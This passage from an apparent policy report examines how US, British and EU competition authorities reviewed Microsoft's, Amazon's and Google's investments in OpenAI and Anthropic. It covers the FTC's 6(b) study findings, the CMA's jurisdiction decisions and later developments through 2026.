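The 2023 Merger Guidelines were meant to make digital deals easier to challenge, and Moss thought they might help. To test whether they had, Snyder identified 41 deals by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between January 2024 and June 2026. He found that the agencies had challenged none of them under Section 7. The Justice Department reviewed and cleared even the $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, which Google had reported.

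Snyder then examined ten of the deals and concluded that the agencies could have built a case against each using the guidelines' newer theories, such as the loss of a company that might have become a rival. He chose the ten partly because they suited those theories, so the sample doesn't show how many of the 41 were suspect. He doesn't claim that the government would have won the cases.

Snyder's main explanation is a lack of evidence. The newer theories depend on what a startup might have become, and courts want proof that rarely exists when a company announces a deal. He also finds some support for the view that gaps in the notice rules mattered. Google's $2.4 billion deal for the coding company Windsurf combined a licence with hiring, as the Character.AI deal had, and so needed no notice. OpenAI had earlier tried to buy Windsurf outright, which would have required notice. Snyder can't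 rule out that the guidelines deterred some takeovers, because nobody outside the companies knows which deals they considered and dropped. This also makes Albrecht's explanation hard to test.

The study is less informative about partial ownership. Its list of deals includes none of the three AI partnerships, and the only minority stake on it is Meta's 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Snyder values that stake at $14.3 billion in his table, but in the text he counts it among 32 deals that he treats as below the reporting threshold. He tests only guidelines 4, 6, 8 and 9, so his result doesn't show whether guideline 11, which covers partial ownership, works in practice.

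The government may also have more evidence to use against a long-running investment than against a new takeover. Snyder points out that monopoly cases have gone further because the government can show what a company has already done. A Section 7 case against Microsoft's stake could likewise draw on years of prices, product launches and exchanges of information. He recommends that the agencies build this kind of record by setting up permanent teams to follow the largest companies' acquisitions, equity stakes and partnerships, and by using 6(b) studies to obtain information the companies don't publish.

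## What regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union did

The FTC had already examined the three AI deals in a 6(b) study. On 25 January 2024, its commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had 45 days to respond. According to the FTC's announcement, the companies had to hand over their agreements, explain the strategy behind them, and describe the investors' governance rights, the topics of regular meetings and how the partnerships affected product releases. The FTC also asked for their analyses of the deals' effect on competition and anything they had told other governments about the deals.

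The FTC cannot use a 6(b) study to fine the companies or undo a deal. It would have to bring a separate case to do either, though a study's findings can help it decide whether to bring one.

The FTC also has to protect the companies' trade secrets. Its staff blacked out many passages in their January 2025 report and often wrote of "at least one" cloud provider without naming it. Readers can learn that a practice existed, but often not which of the three deals involved it.

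### What FTC staff found

Moss had worried that investors might influence the labs through voting rights. FTC staff found less formal kinds of influence. At least one cloud provider could advise its partner lab's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft was due to keep receiving information from OpenAI even after giving up its observer seat.

At least one deal included a term that restricted competition more directly than a board vote would. The lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its investor's cloud, or reserve a substantially better version for its direct customers. The lab and the cloud provider both sell access to the same models, so the term took away one of the lab's main ways of winning customers from its investor.

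Moss's other worry, the sharing of sensitive information, has the most support in the report. One provider saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some partners placed engineers inside each other's companies, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. All three investors develop their own models, and one provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

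The staff also found some evidence on the investors' incentives, which Moss had raised in her writing on cloud partnerships. Executives at one provider agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made little sense when they had already invested in a lab. The investment may have made the provider less willing to compete with the lab, or the partnership may have saved the provider from duplicating expensive work, which is how Barnett sees these deals. The published passage doesn't show which motive mattered more, or whether the provider cut its own research.

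The evidence on computing power is suggestive at best. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed specialised chips for short periods. Some developers were waiting months for access. Some partner labs received much larger discounts than cloud providers advertised, but staff could not compare these with the discounts other large customers had negotiated privately. Staff warned that a provider might limit other labs' access to help its partner, but reported no case of this. A severe chip shortage would have left startups waiting even if the providers had owned no stakes in AI labs.

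Staff paid more attention to how hard it would be for a lab to leave its cloud provider than Moss had in her remarks on the deals. Some obstacles are contractual. Anthropic, for example, had reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Other obstacles are technical. Amazon and Google offer the chips they design only through their own clouds, and a lab that changes chips may have to rewrite the software that runs on them. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. These obstacles make it easier for a cloud provider to overcharge a lab or cut it off.

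### Ferguson's objection

The staff wrote that their report was "not a formal legal or economic analysis" and that assessing the partnerships' effects on competition was beyond its scope. Such an assessment would need evidence from competitors and other companies that had not received orders.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, voted to publish the report but thought the staff should have left out their section on possible consequences. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that the study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships. His fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak joined the statement.

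This is a fair criticism of the warnings about computing access, which depend on what a provider might do in future. It applies less to the findings on contract terms and information sharing, which come from the companies' own documents. Ferguson valued those findings. Although he objected to the quality of the evidence, he shared the concern and wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from using control over AI developers to suppress future competitors.

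His view carried more weight three days later, when President Trump made him the FTC's chairman. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

### The British test

Moss's point to GZERO Media about foreign competition law explains why Britain could take an interest in OpenAI. But a merger authority must first show that a particular deal falls within its powers, and all three British reviews ended at that stage.

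The CMA can review a completed deal only if it meets three conditions:

- The investor has gained at least material influence over the other company, or has moved up to a higher level of control.
- The other company's UK turnover is above a threshold, which was £70 million in 2024, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
- No more than four months have passed since the deal, or since the CMA was told the material facts, whichever is later.

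The CMA stopped once a deal had failed one of the necessary conditions, so it left several questions open:

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Investor's influence | Undecided | Below material influence | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control |
| UK turnover above the threshold | No | No | Undecided |
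| At least 25% of UK supply | No | Undecided | Undecided |

Amazon's deal did not qualify for a merger review in Britain because Anthropic was still small there. In the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), officials tried various definitions of the companies' products, but none brought their combined share to 25%. They did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but said that its right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues could help establish such influence in some circumstances, as could a lab's dependence on a supplier of computing.

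Google had similar rights, and the CMA did rule on its influence. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains why it found that Google did not have enough influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters.

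Amazon's presence therefore helped persuade the CMA that Google could not steer Anthropic. It is a weaker answer to the concern about incentives, which applies even if Google has no influence over Anthropic.

The case also shows that an authority may know little about a deal that nobody has to report. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the letter setting out Google's special rights. The CMA found out about those rights in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

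### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The Microsoft review took almost 15 months, and its outcome depended partly on the CMA's earlier decisions not to investigate. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. It had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the new partnership agreement, and the CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft's influence did not seem to have grown. By December 2023 it was too late to review the original stake, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

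This sequence shows a weakness in the British rules. An investor can gain influence over a lab while it is too small for the authority to review the deal. If the investor then puts in far more money once the lab is important, that does not trigger a review, because the influence is not new.

The CMA found plenty of evidence that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over the lab's commercial policy. Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA removed the details from the published decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft blocked it.

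OpenAI's account changed during the review. It first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. In September 2024 it told the CMA that Microsoft could use five critical inputs to influence it, and later gave examples. OpenAI was seeking looser terms from Microsoft around that time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. But the CMA found support for much of this account in internal documents.

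There was also good evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft. It had also struck a deal with Apple and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA decided that Microsoft had been influential in Altman's return after his dismissal but had not driven events. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public, and OpenAI's staff and executives had organised much of the pressure on the board.

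The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. It gave particular weight to changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had announced the most important of these in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. Because the CMA was judging the partnership "in its current form", its conclusion does not settle whether Microsoft had control in 2023, when it was OpenAI's only cloud provider and OpenAI had fewer outside investors.

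The CMA had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, and that the two companies might compete less in chatbots and model development, which is close to Moss's concern. Because it lacked jurisdiction, it neither ruled on these worries nor cleared the partnership on competition grounds. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove was among the critics of the outcome, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

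ITIF had argued to the CMA that Amazon's investment was not a merger, because Amazon had bought a minority stake without taking control. The three decisions partly support this argument. The CMA did not treat any of the partnerships as a merger it could review, and it agreed that a non-voting stake gave Google too little influence. But in Britain a minority stake can count as a merger if it brings material influence, and Microsoft admitted having it. The argument matters less in the United States, because Section 7 does not require control.

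### The European Union's test

EU merger law has a higher threshold for review than British law and no equivalent of material influence. Before the European Commission could examine whether Microsoft's investment harmed competition, it had to find "a change of control on a lasting basis", according to a spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2024). Microsoft and OpenAI had not notified the Commission of their partnership, but officials were looking into who controlled OpenAI even before the board dismissed Altman, according to a Commission speech republished by IEU Monitoring (2024).

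In June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the Commission could not treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because it had found no lasting control by Microsoft. "So we are closing this chapter, but the story is not over," she said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder. The Commission would instead examine whether exclusivity clauses between the two companies hurt competitors.

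This second line of inquiry suited the deal better because the EU's rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position do not require one company to control another. But a ban on exclusivity would not have changed Microsoft's financial incentives, and Microsoft gave up most of its exclusive cloud rights in 2025 anyway.

The Commission saw both benefits and risks in AI partnerships. In the speech on IEU Monitoring's site, the speaker considered them "pro-competitive" in principle because they give developers computing and other resources, but warned that exclusivity could entrench companies that were already strong.

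### What has happened since the reviews

The most direct attempt to undo one of the stakes came in November 2024, when the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. A judge had ruled that August that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Anthropic opposed a forced sale, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. For Google alone, that would have closed the gap in the notice rules that lets investors buy non-voting shares without filing.

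In April 2025 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Microsoft and Google about their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked about the terms and raised the possibility that the companies were using the partnerships to avoid antitrust scrutiny. As members of the minority party, the senators could not compel the companies to reply.

Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that the FTC was opening a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering its AI, cloud computing and software licensing businesses. The investigation is separate from the 6(b) study and could lead to a case. The FTC's 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic concern consumer protection rather than antitrust. No authority in the United States, Britain or the EU is known to have brought a competition case against any of the three partnerships.

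When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The restructuring removed doubt about whether Microsoft owned equity and gave it an interest that does not expire once it has recovered its investment. Under the assumptions in the earlier illustration, Microsoft's 27% claim on profit would let it recover $1.35 of every $10 lost when a customer leaves, before counting any share of revenue. The CMA knew in March 2025 that a restructuring was likely, but not how large Microsoft's stake would be or what rights would come with it.

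Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024. In 2026 it put in $5 billion more and committed up to another $20 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. That is at least 25 times the amount Amazon first invested. Google has less room to increase its stake in Anthropic, which a contract caps at 15%, according to Fortune.

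Britain's grounds for dropping the Amazon case have probably disappeared. The turnover threshold has risen to £100 million, but Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion by June 2026, has almost certainly passed it. The CMA would still need to show that a recent deal had given Amazon material influence over Anthropic, and Amazon's shares carry no votes. But the CMA has said that dependence on a supplier of computing can create such influence, and Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon is now far larger than it was when the CMA left open the question of Amazon's influence.
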